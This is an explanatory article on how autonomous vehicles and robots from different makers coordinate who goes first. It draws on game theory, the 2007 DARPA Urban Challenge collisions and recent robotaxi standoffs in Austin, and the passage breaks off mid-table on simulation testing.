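# Coordination conventions among independently designed autonomous agents sharing a space

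## Why two machines that meet need a shared rule

A coordination convention is a rule about who goes first, who gives way or what a signal means, and it works because everyone in the space follows the same one. Human drivers rely on many such rules and rarely think about them. Machines need them once they leave a site that a single company controls. Competing firms run robotaxis on the same streets and delivery drones in the same airspace, and robots from several makers share warehouse floors. When two of these machines meet, different designers have written their software, and neither machine can read the other's program. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why the meeting can go badly even if both machines work as intended and nobody gains from a clash.

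### Two cars on a narrow street

Suppose two driverless cars from different makers come face to face on a street where parked vehicles leave room for only one to pass. Each car can go or pull over and yield, and both choose at the same moment, without exchanging messages. The table shows the value of each outcome, first for car A and then for car B.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 10, 8 |
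| **A yields** | 8, 10 | 0, 0 |

The numbers are made up, but their order is realistic. Passing second is nearly as good as passing first, a standstill is worth nothing to either car, and a crash is far worse than a standstill. This is a coordination game because the two cars do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination fits. Engineers use the same model. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), two cars at a crossing have these two options, and the automated car re-solves the game every few milliseconds and takes the "Nash decision".

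That name comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) defined an equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. "A goes, B yields" is an equilibrium because A would drop from 10 to 0 if A alone switched, and B would drop from 8 to −100 if B alone switched. "B goes, A yields" is an equilibrium for the same reason. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, as long as players may randomise. He also noted that a game can have more than one, and that a player can get more in one equilibrium than in another.

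The street game has a third equilibrium, in which both cars randomise. If the other car goes with probability *p*, going is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* and yielding is worth 8*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 10/118, or about 8.5%, and if both cars go with that probability, neither can do better by changing. This is the only equilibrium in which both cars use the same strategy, so it is the only one available to two cars that run the same software and cannot tell their roles apart.

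If each car decides at random whether to go, with the same probability *p*, both wait 84% of the time, one passes 15.5% of the time, and they crash 0.7% of the time. The average value per car is about 0.7, compared with 9 under any shared rule that picks one car to go. Tuning *p* hardly helps, since the best common value gives 0.69. If the cars drew again after each joint wait, they would need about six draws before at least one went, and roughly one meeting in 23 would end in a crash.

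Making the cars more cautious does not help either. If a crash scores −1,000 instead of −100, each car's equilibrium probability of going falls to about 1%, and both cars wait 98% of the time. This leads to fewer crashes but more standoffs like the ones robotaxis got into in Austin, Texas.

### Conventions and traffic lights

The philosopher David Lewis gave an account of shared rules in *Convention* (1969) that is arguably still the received view in philosophy (*Convention for One Thought*, 2026). One of his examples has the same structure as the narrow street. In his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. Both parties wanted to be reconnected, which required one of them to call and the other to wait. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller calls back. Lewis points out that it would have worked almost as well for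 the called party, the alphabetically first or the older of the two to call back, provided enough people had started doing it.

Lewis first defines a convention, roughly, as a regularity in how the members of a population act in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity solves it. A later version in the same book adds that all this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on) and that some other regularity would also have worked. Penalties play a small part in this account. Lewis argues that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, whatever the highway patrol did.

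A convention gives each machine confidence about what the other will do. In the street game, going beats yielding only if the chance that the other car yields is above 91.5%. Lewis measures how hard it is to coordinate on an outcome by how much confidence the outcome requires. By that measure, coordination is hard on a street where cars could crash head-on.

A machine may not count as party to a convention in Lewis's sense. He says that a child who conforms to a convention of language without having the reasons for doing so is not party to it, and a car that yields because its code makes it yield looks a lot like that child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a looser view, held by the philosopher Tyler Burge, in which the arbitrariness lies in the situation and its history, and the participants need not know that an alternative exists. For engineering,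 the looser view seems good enough. The makers can hold the expectations, since each programs its cars to yield in certain cases because it expects the other makers to program theirs to match.

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), the game theorist Robert Aumann analysed a broader kind of stable arrangement, which he had introduced in 1974. A chance event picks a suggestion for each player, and the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring a suggestion, given that the others follow theirs. Traffic lights are an everyday example. With a signal at each end of the narrow stretch, exactly one car gets a green light, and each car is equally likely to be the one. The car with the green light earns 10 by going and 0 by stopping, because the other car has stopped at red. The car with the red light earns 8 by stopping and −100 by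 going. Neither gains by disobeying, even without police, and over many meetings each car averages 9.

The lamp gives both cars the same event to act on but doesn't control them. Other events would work as well, such as which car entered the street first or whether the clock shows an odd or even minute.

Rival firms have a small conflict in this game over who gets the 10. A fixed rule favouring one firm's cars would be stable, but the other firm would have grounds to complain about it, as it would not with the light. The conflict is sharper in Aumann's own example, the game of chicken, where both players get 6 if both yield, but a player who goes while the other yields gets 7 and leaves the other with 2. The player who yields would much rather the other yielded too, so a rule for chicken is not a convention under Lewis's definition. The economist Robert Sugden argues that stable rules arise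 in such games anyway. A rule for the narrow street does meet Lewis's definition, because once one car goes and the other yields, both lose if either switches.

### Why good reasoning does not settle it

Good planning alone does not settle which of two cars should go. Car A should go if car B will yield, and B will yield if its software predicts that A will go. That prediction depends on what B's software assumes about A's prediction of B, and so on. Lewis found that a reasoner who starts with an expectation at any level of this regress can work back down to a choice, but the expectation has to come from somewhere. Until it does, we are, in his phrase, "windowless monads doing our best to mirror each other". Aumann had the same worry about Nash equilibrium in general. Each player has reason to play their part only if the other will, which sounds circular to many people.

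In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a theory for picking an equilibrium by reason alone. Under their theory, two friends who want to meet at either of two equally good restaurants should each randomise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Because the two cars' situation is also symmetric, they would have to randomise too, which returns them to the 8.5% draw.

Two machines cannot choose just one of themselves as leader if they run the same code in step, start in the same state, occupy mirror-image positions and make no random choices. Dana Angluin published this result in 1980, and Aspnes presents it in *Leader election*, a chapter on distributed computing. In every round, both machines receive the same inputs and move to the same next state, so whenever one declares itself leader, the other does too. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*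 (2026) gives a simple version with two identical robots midway between two charging bays. Both go left or both go right, so they never end up in separate bays.

More computing power does not remove the need for a shared rule. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested game-solving controllers at a crossing, in simulation and on small robotic cars. The decision took at most 0.76 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond control cycle, but when both cars solved the symmetric game, they could still yield to each other and halt indefinitely. When one car was the leader and the other the follower, they passed in order.

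Machines can sometimes avoid a deadlock by choosing at random, but the harm from a wrong choice depends on the task. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, studied the "dining philosophers", who sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours and need two chopsticks to eat. They showed that if the philosophers all follow the same program, with no coin flips and no central coordinator, no such program can guarantee that anybody ever eats. If each philosopher flips a coin to decide which chopstick to try first, and puts it down when the second one is taken, then somebody eats with probability one. A philosopher who picks the wrong chopstick loses almost nothing, but a car that wrongly chooses "go" can lose 100, so the coin in the street game rarely comes up "go". It would be safer for a car to wait for a random time and then creep forward, but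 only if the other car's software treats creeping as a claim to the road, which would already be a shared rule.

When two real cars meet, the cars or their positions always differ in some way. One arrived first, or is heavier, or has a hedge behind it. Such a difference can break the tie, but only if both cars measure it the same way and apply the same rule to it. "The heavier car goes" and "the lighter car goes" are equally sensible rules, but if each car follows a different one, they end up in a standstill or a crash.

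People often solve this problem by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked subjects where and when they would meet a friend in New York if they couldn't agree beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. This worked because they had similar ideas of what stands out, which software from two different firms may not share. Precedent has the same weakness. Lewis imagines that he phoned a friend yesterday, the line failed, and he called back. Today the friend phones him and the line fails again. Yesterday's case supports both "Lewis calls back" and "the original caller calls back" equally well, but today a different person would call back under each rule. The two parties therefore need a tie-break that comes from outside their own reasoning.

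### Five sources of a rule

The most familiar source of a shared rule is law. A yield sign establishes which driver goes first, and software can include that rule. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025) builds traffic rules into a game-theoretic model of driving and tests it in simulation and on real vehicles. When the other road had the yield sign, the automated car went first. The paper distinguishes rules that give definite precedence from rules that leave it indefinite. Where the law is indefinite, the cars still have to work out who goes first.

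A second possibility is a fixed tie-break, such as "the smaller identity number wins". It requires no judgement about which machine deserves to go first, but every machine must have a distinct number, the two must be able to exchange numbers, and all makers must agree on whether the smaller or larger number wins. Collision avoidance systems on airliners use this kind of tie-break.

Before arriving, vehicles can also reserve the narrow stretch for a certain period, and later requests have to fit around earlier ones. The vehicles then resolve conflicts through a register instead of on the street, which takes a few seconds of replanning. Every vehicle must use the register, though, and one that runs late may no longer hold a valid slot.

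A central dispatcher tells A to go and B to wait. Lehmann and Rabin noted that nearly all published solutions to the dining philosophers problem had relied on some kind of central scheduler. A dispatcher is probably the simplest method wherever one party has authority over every machine, but competing firms first have to agree on whose dispatcher to obey.

Machines can learn a rule, in training or from repeated meetings. Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, trained a planner for robots that see one another's positions, speeds and sizes but not their goals. For each encounter, the planner sets a target winding number, which measures how far two robots turn around each other as they pass. Its sign gives the side they pass on. Robots that learned separately can conflict, since one may have learned to pass on the left and the other on the right.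 More shared experience may not solve this. Sugden argues that any record of past meetings fits many patterns, so two learners also need to agree on which pattern to continue.

### Deadlock, collision and endless adjustment

When two machines have no common rule, or have rules that conflict, they can deadlock, with each waiting for the other, or collide because both go. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* found that mismatched roles could produce either outcome, since two followers could yield to each other without end and two leaders could crash. Not every crash is a coordination failure, because cars that agree on who goes first can still collide if one misjudges the other's position. The experiments showed that errors in sensing and position estimates matter on physical cars.

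The remaining failure is endless mutual adjustment, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping to the same side. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025) describes two robots at a narrow doorway, where symmetry can cause oscillation as well as deadlock. Oscillation is harder to detect than deadlock because the machines stay busy. Lehmann and Rabin proved that if a run of their dining philosophers program ever got stuck with nobody eating, every philosopher would almost certainly keep picking up chopsticks forever.

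Fixing one failure can cause another. Suppose both makers try to prevent deadlock by having their cars move forward after a ten-second timer runs out. Two such cars that stop at the same moment will also start at the same moment. If they brake in time, they stop again and the timers restart.

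## Eleven driverless cars on one course: the 2007 Urban Challenge

On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless cars from separate teams raced through the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the event, called the Urban Challenge. Each car had three missions totaling about 60 miles and had to pass a list of checkpoints that its team received five minutes before the start. Professional drivers in thirty Ford Tauruses added traffic, and a chase car followed each driverless car, so by DARPA's count more than 50 vehicles were on the course at once.

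Every team had the same digital map, and every car had to obey the California traffic code. DARPA added a few rules, such as a ban on passing close to an intersection. The cars had little else in common. Each team had written its own software, and the cars exchanged no messages.

The driver of a chase car could pause the robot ahead by radio or, in extreme cases, kill its engine. DARPA could also pause every vehicle on the course, and did so several times during the first mission, according to Oren's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*. The pauses make the record harder to interpret, because they ended some encounters before the cars could resolve them or crash. Officials removed five cars during the first mission. Beeson, O'Quin and colleagues (2008), whose own car had reached the semi-finals, reported in *Multiagent Interactions in Urban Driving* that the other six finished, four of them within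 the six-hour limit.

### Where the traffic code was enough

The traffic code determined how cars should behave in most encounters, including when two cars passed in opposite directions. On a curve, oncoming cars briefly point at each other, and a program that only extended their current motion would predict a head-on crash. Beeson and colleagues avoided this false prediction by assuming that any car on the road would stay in its lane or move to one it could legally enter. Their software treated robots and human drivers alike. They admit that the assumption looks risky when cars pass within a metre or so of each other, but human drivers make it too.

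At a four-way stop, the traffic code gives precedence by order of arrival. Skynet, the Chevrolet Tahoe that Cornell University entered, kept a queue of the cars that had arrived before it. When Talos, the Land Rover from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reached an intersection, it gave precedence to any large object at the other entrances. According to *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, by Leonard, How and colleagues, the other car lost its precedence if it started moving into the intersection, if it vanished from Talos's sensors for more than four seconds, or if a traffic-jam timer ran out. Talos's method did very well in the qualifying trials.

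Precedence by arrival works only if both cars agree on who arrived first. In a test before the race, Talos's sensors briefly lost a waiting car. When they detected it again, the software gave it a new identity number, wrongly counted it as a new arrival, and sent Talos ahead of it.

When Talos had to cross a lane whose traffic had no stop sign, it estimated how many seconds each approaching car would take to reach the point where their paths met. It waited if any car would arrive in under 9 seconds. The margin had been 8 seconds until just before the first qualifying trial on the merging course, when the team raised it to 13. Gaps that long rarely appeared, and Talos completed only 7 laps in 24 minutes. With the 9-second margin, and with the planner preparing a path while the car waited, it completed 10 laps in 12 minutes.

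### Seven incidents

After the race, the MIT and Cornell teams studied their collision together. Their paper, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), also lists every collision or close call between robots that they found in the webcast and the cars' logs.

| Time into the race (approx.) | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h 00 min | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet passed a stalled queue and met two oncoming cars |
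| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben merged towards a car that DARPA had just paused |
| 2 h 00 min | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path |
| 3 h 00 min | Caroline, Talos | Collision in an open area without lanes |
| 4 h 00 min | Odin, Talos | Both entered an intersection, and Talos swerved |
| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | Collision at the entrance to the Main Circuit |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Talos turned left across Ben's path |

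Talos took part in five of the seven. That may be partly due to its software, but the list may also over-represent cars whose logs the two teams had.

In the first incident, Knight Rider had stalled at an intersection with two cars behind it. Skynet waited behind them, then pulled out to pass, which the rules allowed at that distance. XAV-250 turned into the street and came towards Skynet in the same lane, much like the two cars on the narrow street. DARPA paused both cars and let XAV-250 go first. Skynet was too close to the intersection to return to its lane, so it pulled over to the kerb on the wrong side. Ben approached it head-on and stopped, and Skynet's chase car moved aside to let Ben through.

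DARPA's own intervention led to the second incident. Knight Rider had earlier merged in front of Ben, leaving its chase car stuck behind Ben. To reunite the pair, DARPA paused Knight Rider in the right-hand lane, wrongly expecting Ben to pass on the left. Cars had to be in the right-hand lane by the end of that road, and Ben had already checked for space and begun to merge. DARPA paused Ben just in time.

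Caroline and Talos collided in a "zone", an open area like a car park. Talos was heading for the exit with a fence on its left and Caroline on its right. As Caroline crept forward, Talos kept replanning its path further to the left. On a road, both cars would have kept right, but the map gave no lanes or directions inside a zone. A keep-right rule would have sent Talos to the other side of Caroline, where there was free space. The rule might not have prevented the collision, because Talos's software had classed Caroline as a fixed object, and Leonard and colleagues do not know why Caroline kept advancing.

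### How Talos and Skynet collided

An hour and a half later, Skynet reached the end of George Boulevard, where it had to turn onto a one-way oval road called the Main Circuit, with concrete barriers close on its right. Skynet's software drew each lane as a polygon by joining the map's GPS points with straight lines. On this sharp turn, the polygon left out much of the real lane, and the barriers filled much of what remained. The planner could not choose a path outside the polygon, so small variations in the laser readings could make the turn look impossible, and Skynet kept tapping its brakes.

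Skynet's software then assigned some sensor readings to the wrong object, and a phantom obstacle appeared in the lane. The software deleted it after about two seconds, but by then the planner had declared the lane blocked and started a recovery procedure. Skynet reversed almost to the stop line and retried the turn, ignoring small obstacles, but again found no path. The procedure moved to its highest level, which removed the lane limits from the planner, but the barriers still seemed to block the way. The team had forbidden a second reverse to prevent an endless loop, so Skynet stopped and started a timer. A team member told Oren that a bug in the throttle controller had stalled the car, but the account Fletcher and colleagues give from the logs points to perception and planning instead.

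Talos had meanwhile stopped behind Skynet's chase car, where it should have stayed. Two lanes merged into one shortly before the intersection, and a bug in Talos's software kept smoothing out the boundary between them after the second lane had ended. This made the remaining lane 3 metres too wide on the left, and Talos found a path around the chase car without entering its passing mode. It waited while Skynet backed over the stop line, then drove up to the line once Skynet had moved forward. No traffic was coming from the left on the Main Circuit, so Talos entered the intersection.

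Talos's software represented Skynet as a cluster of fixed objects. MIT had chosen to sort objects into moving and fixed ones rather than identify vehicles, because errors in identifying vehicles had caused failures elsewhere. Since fixed objects can seem to move when the observing car moves, the software counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second. It also left out the usual safety margin in front of and behind an object inside an intersection, on the assumption that such objects were signposts, traffic islands or trees.

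Just as Talos pulled out to pass on the left, the laser readings shifted again and Skynet's planner found a path. Skynet moved off at about 1.5 metres per second. Talos would have treated it as a moving car and yielded only at twice that speed. Skynet's software ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane polygon. The planner had stopped using that polygon to limit Skynet's own path, but another part of the software still used it to decide which cars to consider. Skynet's side sensors gave only a weak estimate of position and none of speed.

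Talos then steered right, across the front of Skynet, to line up with its lane on the Main Circuit. The following log data cover the final second, with contact at time zero.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| about −1,000 ms | Skynet starts tracking Talos as a moving object |
| −550 ms | Talos's planner loses its last safe path and starts to replan |
| about −500 ms | Talos is too close for Skynet to track, and Skynet's software assumes it will keep its speed and heading |
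| −400 ms | Talos is coasting, and DARPA pauses it |
| 0 ms | The cars touch, with Talos moving at 1.5 metres per second |
| +750 ms | Talos comes to rest |

Skynet did not change speed or direction before contact. Talos's emergency plan was to brake as hard as possible while steering along its last valid path, which led right, towards Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that the planner should have relaxed the lane limits at this point, because avoiding a crash matters more than staying in lane. Talos also had little need to hurry into its lane. MIT had tuned that behaviour in trials with oncoming traffic, but the Main Circuit had none. Both cars had minor scrapes and finished the race.

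### What a stop means

Half an hour before the collision, Talos was waiting at a stop line while Odin, the car from Virginia Tech, approached. Odin stopped as it entered the intersection. Because Odin's speed was now zero, Talos's estimate of the time to collision jumped to infinity, and Talos started to cross. Odin then set off too, moving faster than Talos. Talos braked and swerved hard to the left, Odin completed its turn, and Talos followed it down the road without DARPA needing to step in.

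The same thing happened with Ben near the end of the race. Talos was waiting to turn left, Ben approached and stopped, and Talos began its turn. Ben then entered the intersection too. This time Talos did not react, because Ben was moving slowly enough to count as a fixed object and was too far to the right to affect Talos's planned path. The cars avoided contact only because Ben stopped again.

In both cases Talos's software treated a stop as permission to go, while the other car had only paused. A car can stop to let another go first, but also to check the road or to obey a rule that requires a stop before going. Talos itself sometimes stopped because of such a rule. The race map did not show whether a car had to stop at certain exits, so MIT programmed a full stop wherever two such exits crossed and neither had a stop sign. Another team's car could easily have mistaken one of these stops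 for a signal to go first.

That may be what happened in the first meeting with Caroline. Leonard and colleagues report that Talos paused on entering the intersection and had started moving again when Caroline turned left across it. Caroline's reasons are unknown, but the order of events was the same as with Odin and Ben, with Talos as the car that paused. This time Talos's software registered Caroline as a moving car and began an emergency stop just before DARPA paused both cars.

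### Perception faults and missing conventions

One way to separate the two kinds of failure is to ask what would have happened if each car had known exactly where everything was and how fast it was moving. By that test, perception errors and bugs mostly caused the crash between Talos and Skynet. Without the phantom obstacle and the cramped lane polygon, Skynet would probably have completed its turn before Talos arrived. If the lane had been drawn at its true width, Talos would have queued behind the chase car. If Talos had recognised a car moving at 1.5 metres per second, it would have yielded.

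In the near misses with Odin and Ben, however, Talos's software correctly detected that the other car had stopped. Better sensors would have measured the same zero speed, and Talos would have set off at the same moment. They might have helped Talos react once Ben began to creep, but by then both cars had entered the intersection. The cars lacked a shared rule about what a stop means when the stopped car may have the right to go first.

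A missing rule also played some part in the Skynet crash. Fletcher and colleagues point out that even perfect detection can show only a car's current path, not that a stopped car is about to start. Skynet looked much like the parked cars that Talos had driven past in the qualifying trials. Some other teams handled this better by marking any object that had once moved, so that their software did not treat a car waiting in a queue as a fixed object.

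According to the same paper, human drivers prefer never to drive directly in front of an occupied car, even a stationary one. Ben's chase driver followed this rule in the first incident and mounted the kerb to get around Skynet, though Ben had just shown that there was enough room without doing so. The opposite rule, that a stopped car must wait until a passing car is clear, would also work if every car followed it, because passing close in front of a stopped car would then be safe. The two teams had each chosen a rule without the other's car in mind. Talos's software in effect relied on the second rule, since it treated a stopped object as one that would stay where it was. Skynet's software acted as if the first rule applied and other cars would keep out of its way.

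Human drivers may have compensated for some of these gaps. Leonard and colleagues write that Talos generally drove among human traffic without incident, and that its problems came from other robots at slow speed. People can adapt to a strange car within seconds, and the traffic drivers were professionals who knew which cars were robots. The MIT team had considered running Talos's software against itself in simulation, but dropped the idea for lack of time and later regretted it. This might have exposed the problem with stops, since two copies that halted together could each calculate an infinite time to collision and set off together. It would not have shown the team a car that reverses out of a clear intersection.

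### Eye contact and radio

In car parks and at intersections, drivers often make eye contact to check that they have understood each other. At a debriefing after the race, DARPA said that its traffic drivers had found it unnerving to have nobody to look at, and had watched the robots' front wheels to judge where they would go. The wheels show which way a car is about to turn, but give little indication of whether a stopped car is about to start.

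Fletcher and colleagues conclude that a car needs to estimate what other road users intend, beyond what their motion shows. They expect that radio messages between cars have a good chance of conveying intent better than eye contact does. Odin could have broadcast that it was only pausing. Skynet's case is harder, because its planner had no path until the moment the car moved off. A message such as "waiting" could have made matters worse by seeming to confirm that Skynet was safe to pass. Skynet would have needed to broadcast that it would go as soon as it found a way through.

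Stating an intention also does not settle who goes first. If Talos and Odin had both announced that they were about to cross, they would still have needed a rule to decide the order. They would also have needed a common message format, which the written standards for cars later addressed.

The paper names three other obstacles to relying on radio: many cars will not have the equipment, some that do will send inaccurate data, and an opponent may block the channel. Such blocking, known as denial of service, mattered to DARPA because it wanted driverless vehicles for the military, which cannot count on cooperation from other vehicles. The paper therefore proposes that a car start from very conservative assumptions about its neighbours and relax them only when it receives a message about their intentions. Jamming the radio would then make the car slower, but should not make it more dangerous.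 The loss of speed could still be large, as it was for Talos on the merging course, where it waited for gaps of 13 seconds.

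## Robotaxis of rival companies in the same streets

Austin, Texas, is the closest thing on public roads to the 2007 race. Waymo (owned by Alphabet), Zoox (owned by Amazon) and Tesla all run driverless taxis there. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that no other city had all three services in late October 2026. Waymo began taking paying passengers in Austin in March 2025. Zoox followed in March 2026, and Tesla opened its Cybercab to the public that September. As in the race, each company wrote its own software, and the cars exchange no messages with rival cars.

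The article puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250 cars. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla had more than 1,000 robotaxis registered by late October, but across Texas, not just in Austin. The companies' mileage in Austin is easier to compare. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles there without a safety monitor in the week ending 18 October. Waymo's cars averaged 406,000 miles a week there from April to June. In San Francisco, Zoox competes with Waymo by offering free rides, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

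If two fleets use the same streets at the same hours, the number of encounters between their cars is roughly proportional to the product of the fleet sizes, so doubling both fleets would produce about four times as many.

### Three encounters in Austin

In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a Waymo and a Zoox face to face on a narrow Austin street with parked cars on both sides. A Tesla Cybercab was stuck in the same jam. 凤凰网 reports, based on a description from the person filming, that the Waymo kept edging forward and did not give way. The Cybercab reversed to make room, but several rounds of moving back and forth did not clear the street. The report does not say what the Zoox did or how the standoff ended. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a blog post that includes the video, does not give the ending either, and neither source includes a statement from the companies.

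One car edged forward and another reversed, but the jam continued. Those moves would have cleared the street if there had been only two cars. A third car makes coordination harder, because reversing helps only if the car that reverses is the one in the way and has space behind it.

凤凰网 blames the lack of any way for rival systems to negotiate who goes first. That is plausible, but the video cannot rule out other causes. For example, one car may have misjudged the width of the gap, in which case a shared rule about who goes first would not have helped. Someone would have to compare the three cars' logs to find out, as MIT and Cornell did after their collision in 2007, but companies competing for the same passengers have less reason to share logs than the universities did.

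A jam in early November began with a driving error. Chase Dowling, who was riding in a Cybercab, said that a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, while a second Waymo came up behind. Dowling's photographs, which Alvarez reproduces, show the Cybercab boxed in between the two. Traffic law makes clear which car was in the wrong place, but a car that follows the law can still have no legal or physical way out. The Cybercab could not back up until the second Waymo did. Waymo could have cleared the jam alone by moving either of its cars.

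The companies' cars had also nearly collided that February. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* (Shaikh, 2026) describes an influencer's video in which a Waymo turns onto a road, apparently crossing the yellow lines, and a driverless Tesla swerves to avoid it. The swerve could work without any agreement between the cars, as long as the Waymo did not correct its path towards the same side.

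### What traffic law leaves open

Traffic law usually determines who goes first. When two cars reach a four-way stop at the same time from different roads, California's Vehicle Code breaks the tie by requiring the car on the left to yield to the one on its right. Two cars can apply this rule without exchanging messages, but it fails if four cars arrive together, because each has another on its right. Merges are usually simpler because a driver may change lanes only when it is safe, so the car already in the lane goes first.

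The law is less helpful when two cars meet head-on in a narrow gap. On a road with one lane each way, Texas law requires drivers going in opposite directions to keep right and give each other half the road, or as much of it as possible. Both drivers have the same duty, so the rule doesn't settle which of them should back up. California has a rule that breaks the tie, but it applies only on hills. If the road is too narrow for two cars to pass, the driver going downhill must yield and, if necessary, reverse to a wider spot.

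Austin cannot write a similar rule for robotaxis because Texas in 2017 barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The state's motor vehicle department has since drawn up its own regulations, which were due to take effect in May 2026.

### Jams within one fleet

Cars that run the same software also interact badly. In August 2024, Waymos in a San Francisco car park honked at one another at night and woke the neighbours. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, which is sensible among human drivers. In a car park full of Waymos, one car backing into a space could make several others honk. Waymo updated the software to stop the honking. It could do this alone because it controlled every car involved, whereas two rival companies would have to make compatible changes.

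In December 2025, a TikTok video showed three Waymos stuck on a San Francisco street. *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) reports that one had lightly hit another that was apparently pulling out of a driveway, and that both stopped and blocked a third. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* describes the street as steep and narrow, which left little room to go around them. A car has good reason to stay put after a collision, and that may explain the jam better than confusion over which car should go first. EVwire also covered a video of two Waymos colliding in a Phoenix car park, but had no details of the cause.

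When cars run identical software, an obstacle that stops one can also stop those behind it. In November 2026, 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. According to *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026), the van had apparently parked in a traffic lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing. A queue of human drivers would probably have included someone willing to cross the line. The Waymos all followed the same rule, so their individually defensible choices blocked the street.

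### Remote staff

When a robotaxi cannot find a way forward, it can request help from a person. At Waymo and Zoox, this person looks through the car's cameras and answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a path, but the car's own software does the driving.

Remote help works well for a car stuck behind a fallen branch, but in a jam between two companies' cars, each helper can direct only their own company's car. If the Waymo helper and the Zoox helper both decide to wait, the deadlock continues. If both tell their cars to back up, the cars may meet again in the same gap. The helpers face the same coordination problem as the cars. They could settle it quickly by phone, but they would need to know whom to call.

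The helpers' work also grows faster than the fleets do. If two companies each put ten times as many cars on the same streets, and the chance that a meeting ends in a jam stayed the same, there would be about a hundred times as many jams between the companies, or ten times as many per car. A company with a fixed number of helpers per hundred cars would fall behind unless its software got better at avoiding jams. Requests for help can also come all at once, as they would if 23 cars behind one van asked together.

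Sometimes remote help does not clear the road in time. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. An officer appeared to speak to the company through the car's external speaker, then got in and drove it away, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and that the officer had assisted. Motor1 reported another case in which two Waymos held up traffic at a light for 50 minutes, until a driver called the police.

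An officer could drive the Waymo because it had a steering wheel. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted at the Cybercab's launch that it has no wheel or pedals, and the Zoox has none either. If remote help fails, these cars are much harder to move by hand.

### What crash reports can show

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but these reports do not provide a ready count of collisions between rival robotaxis. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, a public index, lists 2,686 reports from 11 manufacturers. It gives the reporting company, vehicle, place and speed for each, but has no column showing whether the other vehicle was also automated. To count crashes between companies, someone would have to read the narratives or match pairs of reports. Matching is unreliable because,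 as NHTSA warns, several reports may describe the same crash without enough information to link them.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one narrative of contact between two automated cars, but both were Waymos. In Mesa, Arizona, in June 2025, one was passing the other when a passenger opened a door, which hit the stopped car's mirror. Both cars were driving themselves, but the collision had nothing to do with yielding.

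None of the accounts of the three encounters in Austin mentions contact between rival cars. Even a complete count of collisions would miss the October standoff, because a deadlock without contact is not a collision. The number and duration of such jams would be a better measure of whether the companies' rules are compatible.

### Testing a car against copies of itself

Simulated tests usually place one automated car among scripted vehicles, which follow a fixed path or very simple rules. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a collision that this kind of test can miss. An automated car avoids a scripted one, but when automated software controls both cars, with the same starting points and destinations as before, they collide because each keeps adjusting to the other.

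In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues tested this kind of interaction with DoppelTest, a program that puts a separate copy of the same driving software in every car. They tested version 7.0 of Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, on a digital map of a street in Sunnyvale, California, with one set of traffic lights and one junction with stop signs.

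DoppelTest gives each copy the exact position, heading and speed of the others instead of what its sensors would detect. This rules out sensing errors, so any collision must come from how the software predicts and plans.

The program searches for problems using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising candidates. Each candidate is a 30-second scene with at least two cars, their routes and starting times, the timing of the traffic lights, and sometimes pedestrians. Scenes score well if road users come close together, the cars make many different decisions, their routes cross, or a car breaks a rule.

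In 240 hours, DoppelTest found 165 scenes with a violation. Huai and colleagues checked them by hand and discarded 42 in which a scripted pedestrian had walked into a slow car that had the right of way. The other 123 revealed eight kinds of fault in Apollo.

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
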